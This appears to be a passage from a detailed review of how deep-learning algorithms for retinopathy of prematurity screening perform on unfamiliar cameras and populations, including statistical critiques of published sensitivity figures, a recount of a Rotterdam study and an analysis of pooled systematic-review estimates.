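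The usual textbook interval, *s* ± 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), doesn't help when the observed sensitivity *s* is 100%, because its width is then zero. Ying and colleagues recommend the exact interval or the similar Wilson interval when the sample is small or sensitivity is close to 100%.

The confidence interval for sensitivity also has to be based on the number of infants with ROP, not the total number tested. Ortiz and colleagues report a per-infant sensitivity of 93.3% with an interval of 86.4% to 100%, which matches a sample of all 50 infants in this comparison. Judging by the percentages, only about 15 of them had ROP, and the network detected 14. The exact interval for 14 of 15 is 68% to 99.8%.

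Repeated examinations of the same infant cause a similar problem, because they are not independent. If 20 diseased infants have four examinations each and the algorithm flags all 80, the formula gives a lower bound of 95% for sensitivity. But if the algorithm is certain to flag an infant every time after flagging it once, there are only 20 independent results, and the bound is 83%. The correct bound is somewhere between these two figures. Derks and colleagues' lower bound of 94.7% for type 1 ROP is consistent with counting 68 examinations, although the hospital treated only 12 infants.

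The two eyes of one infant are also correlated. In Ying and colleagues' sample, 20 infants had disease in both eyes and nine in only one. When they treated all the eyes as independent, the confidence interval for sensitivity was 22.4 percentage points wide. It widened to 23.9 points when they used a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws infants at random, keeps both eyes of each, and recalculates sensitivity. The correction was small, but it should grow with the number of examinations per infant. If the observed sensitivity is 100%, the bootstrap gives an interval of zero width, because every new sample also has a sensitivity of 100%. The exact bound with one result per infant is then a simple and cautious choice.

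### Calibration and local thresholds

An algorithm is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens. If it gives 100 infants a 20% probability of disease, about 20 of them should have it. The AUROC does not measure calibration. Riley and colleagues describe a model for predicting death after a heart attack that had an AUROC of 0.81 in new patients but overestimated risks above 20%. They recommend plotting predicted against observed risk as a smooth curve, since averages over a few groups can hide such errors.

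Testers can plot the share of infants with more-than-mild ROP at each vascular severity score, even though the score is not a probability. If that share is 20% at a score of 3 in one hospital and 50% in another, the score means something different in each.

A change in disease rate alone can upset calibration. Writing *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the old and new rates, and assuming that diseased and healthy eyes look the same in both places:

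new odds = old odds × [*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂)] / [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)]

If an output of 50% matChes the true risk in a population where 20% of infants have disease, the same output would correspond to a risk of only 7.5% where 2% have it. Sensitivity and specificity at the old threshold would not change. Poor calibration is therefore a reason to investigate the threshold, but it doesn't prove that the algorithm is missing more disease.

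Some corrections also do not fix the threshold problem. Ortiz and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This can correct overconfidence, but it does not change the order of the images or move any of them across a 50% cutoff, so it could not correct for a camera that lowers every score.

Moving the threshold can fix that, provided the network still ranks the infants well. Testers can legitimately do this if they choose the new threshold on one group of local infants and measure accuracy on another. They should also report the result at the original threshold, because a hospital that installs the algorithm without adjusting it will get that result.

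Using the same infants to set the threshold and to test it makes the classifier look more accurate than it is. With 20 diseased infants, testers can set the threshold just below the lowest of their scores and report a sensitivity of 100%. Among new infants, such a threshold would catch 20 of 21 cases on average, or 95%. One such threshold in 40 would catch fewer than 83%, which is also the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval when a test catches 20 cases out of 20. Derks and colleagues suggest looking for camera-specific thresholds, which would need to be confirmed in a new group of infants.

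### What the reporting guidelines require

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what authors should report. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, provide a companion tool for judging whether the study was sound, with 18 questions about the evaluation of a model. The two cover most of the steps above:

| Step | TRIPOD+AI: what authors report | PROBAST+AI: what assessors check |
|---|---|---|
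| Infants | Dates, centres, eligibility and how representative the data are | Whether exclusions left a representative sample |
| Training and test data | Differences in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors | Whether training data leaked into the test |
| Reference standard | Graders' qualifications and any blinding | Whether graders worked without the predictor data |
| Unreadable images | Quality checks and reasons for omitting data | Whether the analysis handled missing data properly |
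| Precision | Justification of sample size, and confidence intervals, including for key subgroups | Whether the sample was large enough |
| Calibration and updating | Any recalibration, and performance afterwards | Whether the measures of performance were appropriate, such as calibration |

*For papers that present a new model, TRIPOD+AI also covers how the developers chose thresholds and how users should handle poor-quality input.*

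Neither TRIPOD+AI nor PROBAST+AI has an item about cameras, but a change of camera belongs among the differences in predictors that TRIPOD+AI requires authors to identify, because the algorithm predicts from the photograph. Read literally, the PROBAST+AI question about graders would count against any study whose reference diagnosis came from the same photographs that the algorithm used. Assessors also complete the model development part of PROBAST+AI if a model has been updated, for instance by adding predictors. This would presumably apply to a network retrained on local images.

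A third guideline, STARD-AI, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, which include most tests of ROP algorithms. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* was published in September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network, so most existing ROP tests predate it. Its protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, argued that the lack of such guidance made it hard for readers to compare accuracy between studies.

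TRIPOD+AI is a reporting checklist and does not prescribe how to test a model, so a study can follow it and still be unsound. Ortiz and colleagues followed it and still published an interval that was too narrow, though readers can notice the error because the study was reported in detail. PROBAST+AI assesses soundness but treats imprecision and applicability as separate matters. A test in which a classifier detects all of only five cases may be unbiased and still provide very little evidence, and the results of a large, unbiased test on RetCam images may not apply to a hospital that uses an ICON camera.

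## How have algorithms done on cameras and populations they were not trained on?

Much of the evidence on networks that grade the retinal vessels comes from six external tests published between 2022 and 2025. Four tested i-ROP DL or a model built on its vascular severity score. The other two tested ROP.AI, an algorithm from New Zealand, and a pair of networks from London. In the i-ROP DL tests, the models missed very few infants with disease severe enough to treat. The rate of false alarms varied far more from place to place, and one set of published figures understates it.

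People who built the algorithm co-wrote each of the six papers. According to mivision, J. Peter Campbell, who co-wrote several of them, is also chief executive of Siloam Vision, the company that licensed i-ROP DL. These ties don't make the results wrong, but a test by people with no stake in the algorithm would be stronger evidence.

### RetCam images from new hospitals

The worst result of the six came from RetCam images. ROP.AI was trained to detect plus disease on photographs graded by a single ophthalmologist in New Zealand, where it reached a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 98%. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Multicenter Validation of Deep Learning Algorithm ROP.AI for the Automated Diagnosis*, ran it on 8,052 images from routine screening at five Australian hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.75. After they moved the threshold to favour sensitivity, its sensitivity was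 84% and its specificity was 43%.

ROP.AI had lost much of its ability to rank the images. Its AUROC was 0.75, too low for any threshold to give both 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

Bai's master's thesis, *A New Era in the Screening and Diagnosis of Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2022), describes an earlier run of the same test in more detail. That run used 6,945 RetCam images of 885 eyes, and the AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.99 in New Zealand. ROP.AI gives each image a score from 0 (normal) to 1 (plus disease). Normal images averaged 0.43, close to the default threshold of 0.5.

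| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Negative predictive value | Positive predictive value (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (default) | 80% | 58% | 98% | 10% |
| 0.34 (chosen on the test images) | 90% | 40% | 99% | 8% |

ROP.AI's negative predictive value was 99%, meaning that 99% of the images it passed were free of plus disease. Bai presents this as a sign of high performance, but a program that passed every image would have scored 94%, because only 390 of the 6,945 images showed plus disease. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged images that showed plus disease, is more informative. At the lower threshold it was about 8%, since ROP.AI would have flagged about 4,280 images to find 351 with plus disease.

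Bai suggests that the new infants, the new graders and a wider range of views all contributed to ROP.AI's poor performance, and does not list a change of camera. Many of the images on which the algorithm and the doctors disagreed most were dark or slightly blurred. The labels may also have lowered its score. Doctors recorded one diagnosis per eye, and each of the eye's images (nearly eight on average) carried that diagnosis. If an eye had plus disease, an image that showed little of the abnormal vessels would still have been labelled as plus disease, and ROP.AI would have been marked wrong for not detecting it.

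The London networks were also trained on images from one hospital but did much better on RetCam images from elsewhere, so single-hospital training alone does not explain the weaker results above. In *Development and international validation of custom-engineered and code-free deep-learning models*, Wagner, Liefers and colleagues (2023) used 6,141 RetCam images from a neonatal unit with an ethnically diverse population. They designed one network and built the other with a code-free tool, which lets doctors train a network without programming. On external RetCam images, the custom network distinguished healthy vessels from pre-plus or plus disease with an AUROC of 0.975 to 1.000, depending on the dataset, and the code-free network scored 0.969 to 0.995. Both performed about as well as they had on the London images, where they scored 0.986 and 0.989 respectively.

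The two projects labeled their training images differently, which might matter. In London, two junior ophthalmologists graded every image and a senior colleague settled disagreements, whereas one person's judgments were used to train ROP.AI. Wagner and colleagues also had only 338 external test images, from four datasets in the United States, Brazil and Egypt, while the Australian test used nearly every image from routine screening. A small set of images can easily be cleaner than a hospital's daily output, so some of the gap between 0.75 and 0.975 may come from the tests rather than the networks.

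The code-free network was also worse than the custom network at distinguishing pre-plus disease from both healthy vessels and plus disease in the American images, with an AUROC of 0.808 against 0.942. Pre-plus is the rarer and more borderline category, and a single figure for "pre-plus or worse" would have hidden this weakness.

i-ROP DL has had the largest test on RetCam images from new hospitals. The American half of Coyner and colleagues' multinational test covered 6,245 examinations of 1,545 infants from 11 neonatal units in the Stanford network, SUNDROP. The team had trained and calibrated the system on 2,530 examinations of 843 infants from the i-ROP study. Per examination, the AUROC was 0.985 for type 1 ROP and 0.896 for more-than-mild ROP. The lower figure fits the wide spread of severity scores among type 2 and pre-plus eyes.

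In a harder test on new infants, Cole, Valikodath and colleagues (2022) ran i-ROP DL on RetCam Portable images from Mongolia in *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Retinopathy of Prematurity Screening*. Type 1 ROP was common there, at 14.0%, and the median severity score was 2.7. The algorithm detected plus disease with an AUROC of 0.968 and an AUPRC of 0.823, which is good for a different population, though a little below the same study's result in Nepal with an unfamiliar camera.

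### From the RetCam to the 3nethra

Cole and colleagues tested i-ROP DL on 3nethra images in Nepal, where it reached an AUROC of 0.999 and an AUPRC of 0.993. The Mongolian result was worse, though it should have been better if the camera were the main obstacle. Mongolia's higher disease rate should also have raised its AUPRC.

Only 2.2% of the Nepali sample had type 1 ROP, so the near-perfect ranking there is based on few severe cases. The ranking also does not show whether the RetCam threshold would have worked on the 3nethra. The North American network in *Deep learning for the diagnosis of stage in retinopathy of prematurity* ranked Nepali images well but missed half of the lesions, and Cole and colleagues' abstract does not report sensitivity at a fixed threshold.

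The London networks lost accuracy on the 3nethra. For healthy vessels against pre-plus or worse, the custom network's AUROC fell to 0.891 (95% confidence interval 0.783 to 0.977) and the code-free network's to 0.865 (0.742 to 0.965). The intervals are wide, so the true loss could be anywhere from almost none to severe. Wagner and colleagues still advise care with any camera that did not supply the training images. That seems right, because both networks' AUROCs fell by about a tenth on the 3nethra but held steady on RetCam images.

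i-ROP DL ranked 3nethra images almost perfectly and the London networks did not, probably in part because the tasks differed. Cole and colleagues tested how well i-ROP DL separated plus disease from everything milder, while Wagner and colleagues tested the London networks on the boundary between healthy and pre-plus, where experts disagree more. Even on its own RetCam images, i-ROP DL ranked abnormal vessels in general less well than plus disease. But the task can't explain the London networks' whole drop, because they had scored above 0.98 on the same task in London. i-ROP DL's separate vessel-mapping step may also have helped, but the two studies used different infants and graders, so comparing them can't show whether it did.

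Coyner and colleagues also tested i-ROP DL on 5,635 examinations of 2,699 infants in India, from 48 neonatal units served by the Aravind eye hospitals, whose screening programme used both RetCam and 3nethra cameras. For the two cameras combined, the AUROC per examination was 0.982 for type 1 ROP and 0.920 for more-than-mild ROP, about the same as in the United States. i-ROP DL had higher sensitivity and lower specificity on RetCam images than on 3nethra images, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2024).

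Slightly lower severity scores on the 3nethra would explain that pattern, and a lower threshold could correct for them. But the infants may also have differed between cameras. If the units with RetCams treated sicker babies, a different mix of obvious and mild disease could have produced the same pattern.

### Was the sensitivity 100% or 97.3%?

Coyner and colleagues report that every infant who developed type 1 ROP screened positive, 18 of 18 in the United States and 68 of 68 in India. Derks and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with that study, cite a sensitivity of 97.3% for the same algorithm on the Indian 3nethra images, but both figures can be right.

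Eyes On Eyecare's *AI system detects severe ROP with 100% accuracy* (2024) describes one baby who screened negative at the examination where doctors diagnosed type 1 ROP but had screened positive at an earlier one. Coyner and colleagues counted this baby as detected because they accepted a positive result from any examination up to the diagnosis. The baby would count as missed if they had used only the examination at which doctors made the diagnosis.

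If 37 of the 68 Indian infants with type 1 ROP had 3nethra images and the other 31 had RetCam images, one miss in the 3nethra group would give the 97.3% (36/37) that Derks and colleagues cite. The 37 is inferred from the percentage and is not a published count. The exact 95% confidence interval for 36 of 37 runs from about 86% to 99.9%, so the data do not show that detection of type 1 ROP was worse with the 3nethra than with the RetCam.

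The relevant figure depends on what a programme does after a positive result. If a flagged infant stays under an ophthalmologist's care, the later negative result does no harm, because the algorithm's results no longer determine what happens to the infant. If the ophthalmologist finds nothing urgent and returns the infant to automated screening, the algorithm could miss the disease just when it needs treatment. According to Eyes On Eyecare, the researchers drew lessons from the case about field of view, the subjectivity of plus disease and the need for "clinical safeguards".

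With no missed cases, the lower confidence bound on sensitivity is 81% for a group of 18 infants and 95% for a group of 68. The American result, based on 18 infants, is therefore compatible with a worrying miss rate of up to 19%, even though the RetCam was the training camera. In an older North American test on RetCam images, which Derks and colleagues also cite, sensitivity for type 1 ROP was 94.0% at a threshold of 3.0.

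For more-than-mild ROP, sensitivity per examination was 83.5% in the United States and 80.8% in India. The abstract also lists 82.2% (81.2% to 83.1%) and 87.8% (86.8% to 88.7%) as if they were sensitivities for type 1 ROP, but they are almost certainly specificities. The intervals are far too narrow for sensitivities, because an interval of about one percentage point either way at 82% requires roughly 6,000 examinations, nearly the whole American dataset, and only 18 of the American infants had type 1 ROP. Specificities of this size would also agree with a second summary by the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2024), which reports both sensitivity and specificity above 80%.

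Neither test dataset included an infant who already had a detached retina. According to the Academy's first summary, the researchers suggested that a person review every infant's first examination, so that the algorithm is never the only check for this condition.

### Predicting treatment from one examination

In another, harder test of i-ROP DL, Aaron Coyner's group tried to identify from one early examination which infants would need treatment later. They combined the vascular severity score with gestational age at birth, as they had already done for American infants. Shaw's *Using AI to Screen for ROP in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* describes how the adapted model performed in programmes in India, Nepal and Mongolia.

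The study covered 3,760 infants and used each infant's first examination after 30 weeks' postmenstrual age. The team fitted the model on Indian data and tested it on separate data from all three countries. The Indian test therefore used new infants from a population the adapted model had already been fitted on. Sensitivity was 100% in each country, and specificity ranged from 46% to 78%, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2022).

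| Test data | Treated infants, all flagged | Lower bound for sensitivity | Specificity | Median warning before diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | about 27 | 87% | 63% | 2 weeks |
| Nepal | about 6 | 54% | 78% | 0.5 weeks |
| Mongolia | about 53 | 93% | 46% | 0 weeks |

*The numbers of treated infants follow from the confidence intervals in AJMC's account.*

Of the three perfect sensitivity scores, the Nepali one is weak evidence because it rests on six cases. A model that misses one case in ten would still catch all six 53% of the time (0.9 to the power 6). The best evidence on sensitivity comes from Mongolia, but specificity was worst there, with the model flagging more than half of the infants who never needed treatment. The Mongolian infants in Cole and colleagues' test had higher severity scores than the Nepali ones, so the untreated group probably included more babies with real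 but milder disease. If so, a threshold that suits Nepal would raise many more false alarms in Mongolia, whichever camera took the pictures.

The median warning in Mongolia was zero weeks, so at least half of the treated infants there got no advance notice. The model was mostly detecting disease that doctors diagnosed at the same visit. It did more predicting in India, where Shaw reports a maximum of 11 weeks' notice.

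The Academy cautions that a model based on RetCam photographs may not apply to other kinds of imaging. A newer risk model may avoid this problem. Placide and colleagues simulated a schedule that timed each infant's visits by estimated risk. In the SUNDROP data, it would have avoided 2,356 of 6,090 examinations (39%) without missing an infant who needed treatment. When they replaced the algorithm's severity score with P scores from human graders, sensitivity was still 100%, but the lower end of the confidence interval was 63%, which corresponds to only eight treated infants. If the network could not reliably grade images from a hospital's camera, the hospital could in principle keep the risk model and have a person do the grading, though this would require the labour that automation was supposed to save.

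### A narrower camera in Rotterdam

The ICON shows most clearly what happens when the algorithm often cannot read a new camera's images. Derks and colleagues studied all the infants born in 2021 whom their Rotterdam hospital had screened with this camera. Of 78 eligible infants, 66 had parental consent. On average they were born at 27.4 weeks and weighed 964 g, like the small babies that American programmes routinely screen. The Rotterdam team supplied the images and diagnoses, and the American site managed the algorithm.

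The infants had 213 screening visits, which included 419 single-eye examinations. Only 1,223 of the 4,410 photographs (28%) passed the quality check, and in 60 of the eye examinations no photograph passed. Of the 213 visits, 51 led to automatic referral because an eye was unreadable or not examined.

On the images i-ROP DL could read, its mean severity score still rose with the severity of the disease, from 1.6 in eyes without ROP to 2.3 with mild ROP, 3.5 with type 2 and 6.1 with type 1. The scores of type 2 eyes had a standard deviation of 1.9, so many fell below the referral threshold of 2.9.

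Derks and colleagues combined the results for both eyes of each infant at each visit. They call these results "infant-level", although each covers a single visit. They report a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 72.4% for type 1 ROP, and a sensitivity of 82.0% and a specificity of 77.0% for more-than-mild ROP. They conclude that the algorithm performs about as well on the ICON as on the RetCam.

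### Recounting the Rotterdam results

Those percentages do not measure what a reader would assume. The following recalculation works out the counts behind them from numbers in the paper. Derks and colleagues did not publish this result themselves.

The published confidence interval for the sensitivity of 100% starts at 94.7%, which corresponds to 68 positive visits with no misses. That leaves 145 negative visits out of 213. At the specificity of 72.4%, the algorithm correctly left 105 of these unflagged, so it flagged 108 of the 213 visits. The 68 positive visits are 63.0% of those flagged, which matches the published positive predictive value.

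But only 21 of the 68 Rotterdam visits counted as type 1 ROP were actually cases of it. The 68 consist of 17 readable visits with type 1 ROP and all 51 automatic referrals, of which only four had type 1 ROP, according to the paper's own text. The other 47 were counted as correct detections, even though the infants did not have type 1 ROP and the algorithm had no usable picture of at least one eye.

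The single-eye results confirm this reading. For these, the paper reports 26 readable eyes with type 1 ROP, and adding the 60 unreadable examinations gives 86 positives. If the algorithm missed three, its sensitivity is 83 / 86 = 96.5%, which matches the published figure.

Counting each visit by its true diagnosis and each automatic referral as a referral changes the sums:

- Visits with type 1 ROP: 17 + 4 = 21, all referred. Sensitivity is 21 / 21 = 100%, with a lower bound of 84%.
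- Visits without type 1 ROP: 213 − 21 = 192, of which the algorithm passed 105. Specificity is 105 / 192 = 55%.

For more-than-mild ROP, the published sensitivity of 82.0% corresponds to 82 of 100 positives, again including all 51 automatic referrals. Excluding those referrals, the algorithm flagged 31 of the 49 readable visits with more-than-mild ROP. Ten of the automatic referrals truly had it, so adding them back gives 41 referrals among 59 visits with the condition. The other 154 of the 213 visits did not have more-than-mild ROP, and the algorithm passed 87 of them.

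| | Published sensitivity | Published specificity | Recalculated sensitivity | Recalculated specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, per visit | 100% | 72.4% | 21 / 21 = 100% | 105 / 192 = 55% |
| More-than-mild, per visit | 82.0% | 77.0% | 41 / 59 = 69% | 87 / 154 = 56% |
| Type 1, per eye | 96.5% | 79.3% | 26 / 29 = 90% | 264 / 390 = 68% |
| More-than-mild, per eye | 76.7% | 85.3% | 62 / 96 = 65% | 233 / 323 = 72% |

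The main safety finding still holds. All 21 visits with type 1 ROP led to a referral, although four of those referrals were triggered by missing images rather than a high score. These visits are weaker evidence than 21 separate infants would be, because the same infants came back repeatedly. The hospital treated 12 infants, one of them without a type 1 diagnosis. If the 21 visits were from the other 11, counting each infant once would give a lower confidence bound on sensitivity of 72%.

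Doctors treated the twelfth infant before type 1 ROP developed, and the algorithm had referred the baby only because the images were poor. Derks and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm might not have flagged the baby if the images had been better.

By the recount, the algorithm would have referred 108 of 213 visits, about half, and only 21 of those 108 had type 1 ROP. The positive predictive value is therefore 19%, compared with the published 63%. Of the 87 referrals without type 1 ROP, 47 resulted from missing images and 40 from high scores. Better photography could prevent many of the 47. The published specificity of 72.4% applies only to readable visits, so it is a fair estimate of what Rotterdam might achieve if every image were usable, provided that the unreadable visits resembled the others.

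Better photography would help less with the missed cases. Among readable visits, i-ROP DL flagged 31 of 49 with more-than-mild ROP, or 63%. The overall figure was higher, at 69%, because automatic referral of unreadable visits caught every case among them. A lower threshold could catch more cases in readable visits, but it would reduce specificity further.

The automatic referrals also seem to have affected at least one threshold-free measure, the AUPRC. Three of the 26 readable type 1 eyes scored below 2.9, while 69 eyes without type 1 ROP scored above 2.9, so precision at those three could not exceed about 27%. Even if the other 23 had ranked ahead of every other eye, the AUPRC would have been at most about (23 + 3 × 0.27) / 26 = 0.92. The published value of 0.957 is possible only if unreadable examinations counted as correctly ranked positives.

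The ICON may not explain the whole difference from earlier tests. More-than-mild ROP was present at 28% of the Rotterdam visits, whereas about 6% of infants in the American and Indian programmes ever developed it. Half of the readable eye examinations showed mild ROP, and eyes with mild disease produce more false alarms than healthy eyes do. Even with a RetCam, specificity at the same hospital might have been lower than in Coyner and colleagues' test, where it was at least 80%.

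Training on images from a narrow-field camera does not automatically solve the problem either. In *Efficacy of Smartphone-Based Telescreening for Retinopathy of Prematurity*, Young, Cole and colleagues (2023) photographed 156 Indian infants with smartphone devices and trained a network on most of the images. On the remaining infants, the network found all the disease that needed treatment, with a specificity of 58.6%, compared with 83.5% for human graders reading smartphone images. The network had trained on images from the same devices in the same programme, so this was not an external test. The test group was also very small, as the percentages are consistent with 32 infants, only three of whom needed treatment.

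### The tests side by side

| Test | Camera and place | Target and unit | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | RetCam, Australia | Plus, per image | 0.75 | 84% | 43% |
| Wagner and colleagues, custom network | RetCam, outside Britain | Pre-plus or worse, per image | 0.975–1.000 | — | — |
| | 3nethra | Pre-plus or worse, per image | 0.891 | — | — |
| Cole and colleagues | RetCam, Mongolia | Plus, per examination | 0.968 | — | — |
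| | 3nethra, Nepal | Plus, per examination | 0.999 | — | — |
| Coyner's risk model (2022) | India, Nepal, Mongolia | Later treatment, per infant | — | 100% in each | 46–78% |
| Coyner and colleagues (2024) | RetCam, United States | More-than-mild, per examination | 0.896 | 83.5% | over 80% |
| | RetCam and 3nethra, India | More-than-mild, per examination | 0.920 | 80.8% | over 80% |
| | Both countries | Type 1, per infant | — | 86 of 86 | — |
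| Derks and colleagues, recalculated | ICON, Netherlands | More-than-mild, per visit | — | 69% | 56% |
| | ICON, Netherlands | Type 1, per visit | — | 21 of 21 | 55% |

*A dash means that the figure is missing from the published summary or would not be comparable.*

The rows are not independent. The 2022 risk model and Cole and colleagues' test both used infants from Nepal and Mongolia, and the risk model and the 2024 test both used infants from India, so some babies may well appear in two rows. The rows also cover different targets. Plus disease is easier to rank than more-than-mild ROP, so the difference between an AUROC of 0.999 for one and 0.896 for the other is weak evidence that the algorithm worked better at one hospital than another.

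Within those limits, the camera's make is a poor guide to how well an algorithm will do. ROP.AI did badly on RetCam images, and i-ROP DL did well on 3nethra images. The weak results all came from ordinary screening images that the algorithm could not handle. In the Australian test, ROP.AI had no automatic quality check and gave many of the normal images high outputs. In Rotterdam, i-ROP DL rejected most of what it received and referred the infants to a specialist. The second kind of failure is much safer, but a system that fails this way saves ophthalmologists little time.

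The tests are also far more informative about severe disease on the RetCam and 3nethra than about anything on the ICON, for which all the evidence comes from one hospital and about a dozen treated infants. Two newer studies will not change that. Siloam Vision has registered a test of i-ROP DL at the same threshold of 2.9, but Veeva's *Automated Screening Device to Detect MTMROP* describes images from the American e-ROP study, which used RetCam. DecenTrialz's *Automated Screening Device to Detect MTMROP* lists that test as completed. The other study, on the ISRCTN registry, is a prospective one in Nepal that received ethics approval in November 2024. It will compare an algorithm's severity scores with a reference diagnosis in newly screened infants, so it could show how many images fail and how many infants are referred when a programme there takes images with the test in mind.

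## What do the systematic reviews report, and how far can their figures be trusted?

External tests of ROP networks have given AUROCs from 0.75 in Australia to 0.999 in Nepal. Systematic reviews, which summarise the published studies on a question, report more consistent and mostly higher figures. Most give a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 97%. Both kinds of result can be right, because most studies in the reviews tested a network on images held back from training, which came from the same hospitals and cameras as the training images. A sensitivity of 95% is a reasonable average for that kind of test, but a poor guide to what a hospital with a different camera should expect.

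### Six reviews of many of the same studies

The earliest of the six reviews, by Zhang and colleagues, pooled nine studies containing 15 classifiers. The Australian team that tested ROP.AI reviewed 12 studies and took simple averages. *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of retinopathy of prematurity* (2023) covered 27 studies and gave only ranges. *Image Analysis-Based Machine Learning for the Diagnosis of Retinopathy of Prematurity* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) covered 22 studies. *Application and performance of artificial intelligence in screening retinopathy of prematurity* (Rui Liu, Guina Liu and colleagues, 2024) pooled 11 studies for ROP and nine for plus disease. The newest, by Nikolaidou and colleagues, appeared in September 2026.

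| Review | Search ended | Studies | Sensitivity for ROP | Specificity for ROP | Ratings of the studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | June 2021 | 9 | 95.3% (94.6–95.9) | 97.5% (97.3–97.7) | — |
| ROP.AI team | September 2021 | 12 | 95.7% | 98.2% | — |
| *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of retinopathy of prematurity* | — | 27, not pooled | 71–100% | 74–99% | — |
| Chu and colleagues | October 2022 | 22 | 93% (90–94) | 95% (94–97) | 4 with high or unclear risk of bias |
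| Rui Liu and colleagues | July 2024 | 14, of which 11 pooled | 95% (93–96) | 97% (94–98) | All unclear on timing |
| Nikolaidou and colleagues | End of 2023 | 14, of which 10 pooled | 95.0% (91.5–97.1) | 97.4% (95.3–98.6) | 12 with high or unclear risk of bias |

*Brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. A dash means that the abstract or main text gives no figure. The ranges for the 27 studies cover several targets, including plus disease.*

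Cochrane, known for its rigorous reviews of medical evidence, has an entry called *Artificial intelligence‐based algorithms for the diagnosis of retinopathy of prematurity* (2026). The public listing contains no results and does not show whether the entry is a finished review or a protocol (the plan for a review), so it cannot yet be used to confirm or correct the other six.

The agreement between the reviews is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on many of the same studies. Six of the ten studies that Nikolaidou and colleagues pooled are also among Rui Liu and colleagues' 14. Rui Liu and colleagues also seem to have counted one set of images twice. Two of the studies they included used the same 17,801 photographs from the ROP Collaboration Group, which covers 30 Chinese hospitals, and their table lists the same number of boys and the same number of girls for both studies. Nikolaidou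 and colleagues pointed out this overlap and pooled only one of the two studies.

The ROP.AI team also averaged the external results separately. In the two studies that tested ROP detection on outside images, mean sensitivity was 60% and mean specificity was 88%. The 60% is probably the mean of 85% from a Chinese network in clinical use and the 52% and 44% from the swap between North America and Nepal.

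The external average for plus disease looks much better, with 93% sensitivity and 87% specificity. However, one of the two results in that average matches i-ROP DL's test on 100 images from its own RetCam database, a test that would not count as external under most definitions.

### How the pooling works

Three of the reviews, including the newest, used a bivariate model, which averages sensitivity and specificity together. It works roughly like this:

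1. For each study, divide the number of diseased images the network caught by the number it missed. The Chinese network DeepROP caught 144 and missed 5, so its odds were 28.8 to 1. Do the same for healthy images, of which it passed 148 and wrongly flagged 1.
2. Take the logarithm of both odds, here 3.36 and 5.00. Percentages bunch up just below 100%, and the logarithm spreads them out again.
3. Assume that the true values differ between studies and scatter around a common centre in a two-dimensional bell curve. The model estimates the centre, the spread, and how sensitivity and specificity vary together. Small studies get less weight because chance affects them more.
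4. Convert the centre back into percentages.

The table lists the ten studies in Nikolaidou's pool by first author or system name. J-PROP is the five-classifier platform described in *Automated Explainable Multidimensional Deep Learning Platform of Retinal Images*.

| Study | Place | Images or cases tested | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, 2020 | Taiwan and Japan | 101 | 96.6% | 95.2% |
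| DeepROP, 2018 | China | 298 | 96.6% | 99.3% |
| Hu, 2019 | China | 406 | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| Zhang, 2019 | China | 1,742 | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| Liu, 2023 | China | 2,422 | 85.9% | 91.7% |
| Zhang, 2022 | China | 3,654 | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| Li, 2022 | China | 3,680 | 95.9% | 96.4% |
| Rao and colleagues | India | 7,489 | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| J-PROP | China | 7,492 | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Tong and colleagues | China | 9,772 | 77.8% | 93.2% |

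The unweighted average of the ten log odds for sensitivity is 2.94, which converts to 95.0%, the same as the published figure. The studies' results differ by much more than chance would explain, so the model gives large and small studies fairly similar weights, and size makes little difference to the average. Huang's test, with 59 diseased cases, gets more than half the weight of Tong's, which is listed with 1,841.

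Across all the images combined, the networks detected 8,567 of 9,451 diseased images (90.6%) and correctly classified 95.2% of the healthy ones. The 95% detection rate is also correct, but it describes a typical study rather than a typical image. A reader who sees it beside "37,057 images" may well assume that the networks detected 95% of the diseased images among them.

The published confidence interval, 91.5% to 97.1%, describes the uncertainty about the average, and an individual study can fall well outside it, as Tong's and Liu's did. More useful to a hospital is the prediction interval, the range in which the result of one new study of the same kind would probably fall. Calculated from the published counts with the usual formula, it runs from about 70% to 99%. That range applies only if the new study resembles the first ten, and a test on an unfamiliar camera would not.

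Zhang and colleagues' intervals are even narrower. Their specificity interval is only 0.4 percentage points wide, although accuracy on individual test sets ranged from 85.6% to 98.8%. An interval that narrow reflects the huge number of images and leaves out most of the variation between studies.

### Why do the studies differ so much?

In the ten studies in Nikolaidou's review, networks with higher sensitivity also tend to have higher specificity, with a correlation of about 0.7 between the log odds of the two. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their nine studies. If the networks were equally good and differed only in their thresholds, those with higher sensitivity would have lower specificity. Some of the networks must therefore have been better than others, or some of the tests easier, and the pooled average depends on how many easy tests went into it.

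Rui Liu and colleagues tried to find the causes by comparing groups of studies. For detecting ROP, specificity was 98% in the six single-centre studies and 94% in the five multicentre ones, so the false-alarm rate was three times as high in the multicentre studies. Their sensitivity was also lower, at 93% against 95%. Both differences would be expected if networks do worse on more varied images. For plus disease, however, sensitivity was higher in the multicentre studies, at 98% against 86%.

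The comparison between single-centre and multicentre studies is unreliable in any case, because it counts the same images in both groups. Two of the studies used the ROP Collaboration Group's photographs, and Rui Liu's table lists one with a single centre and the other with 30.

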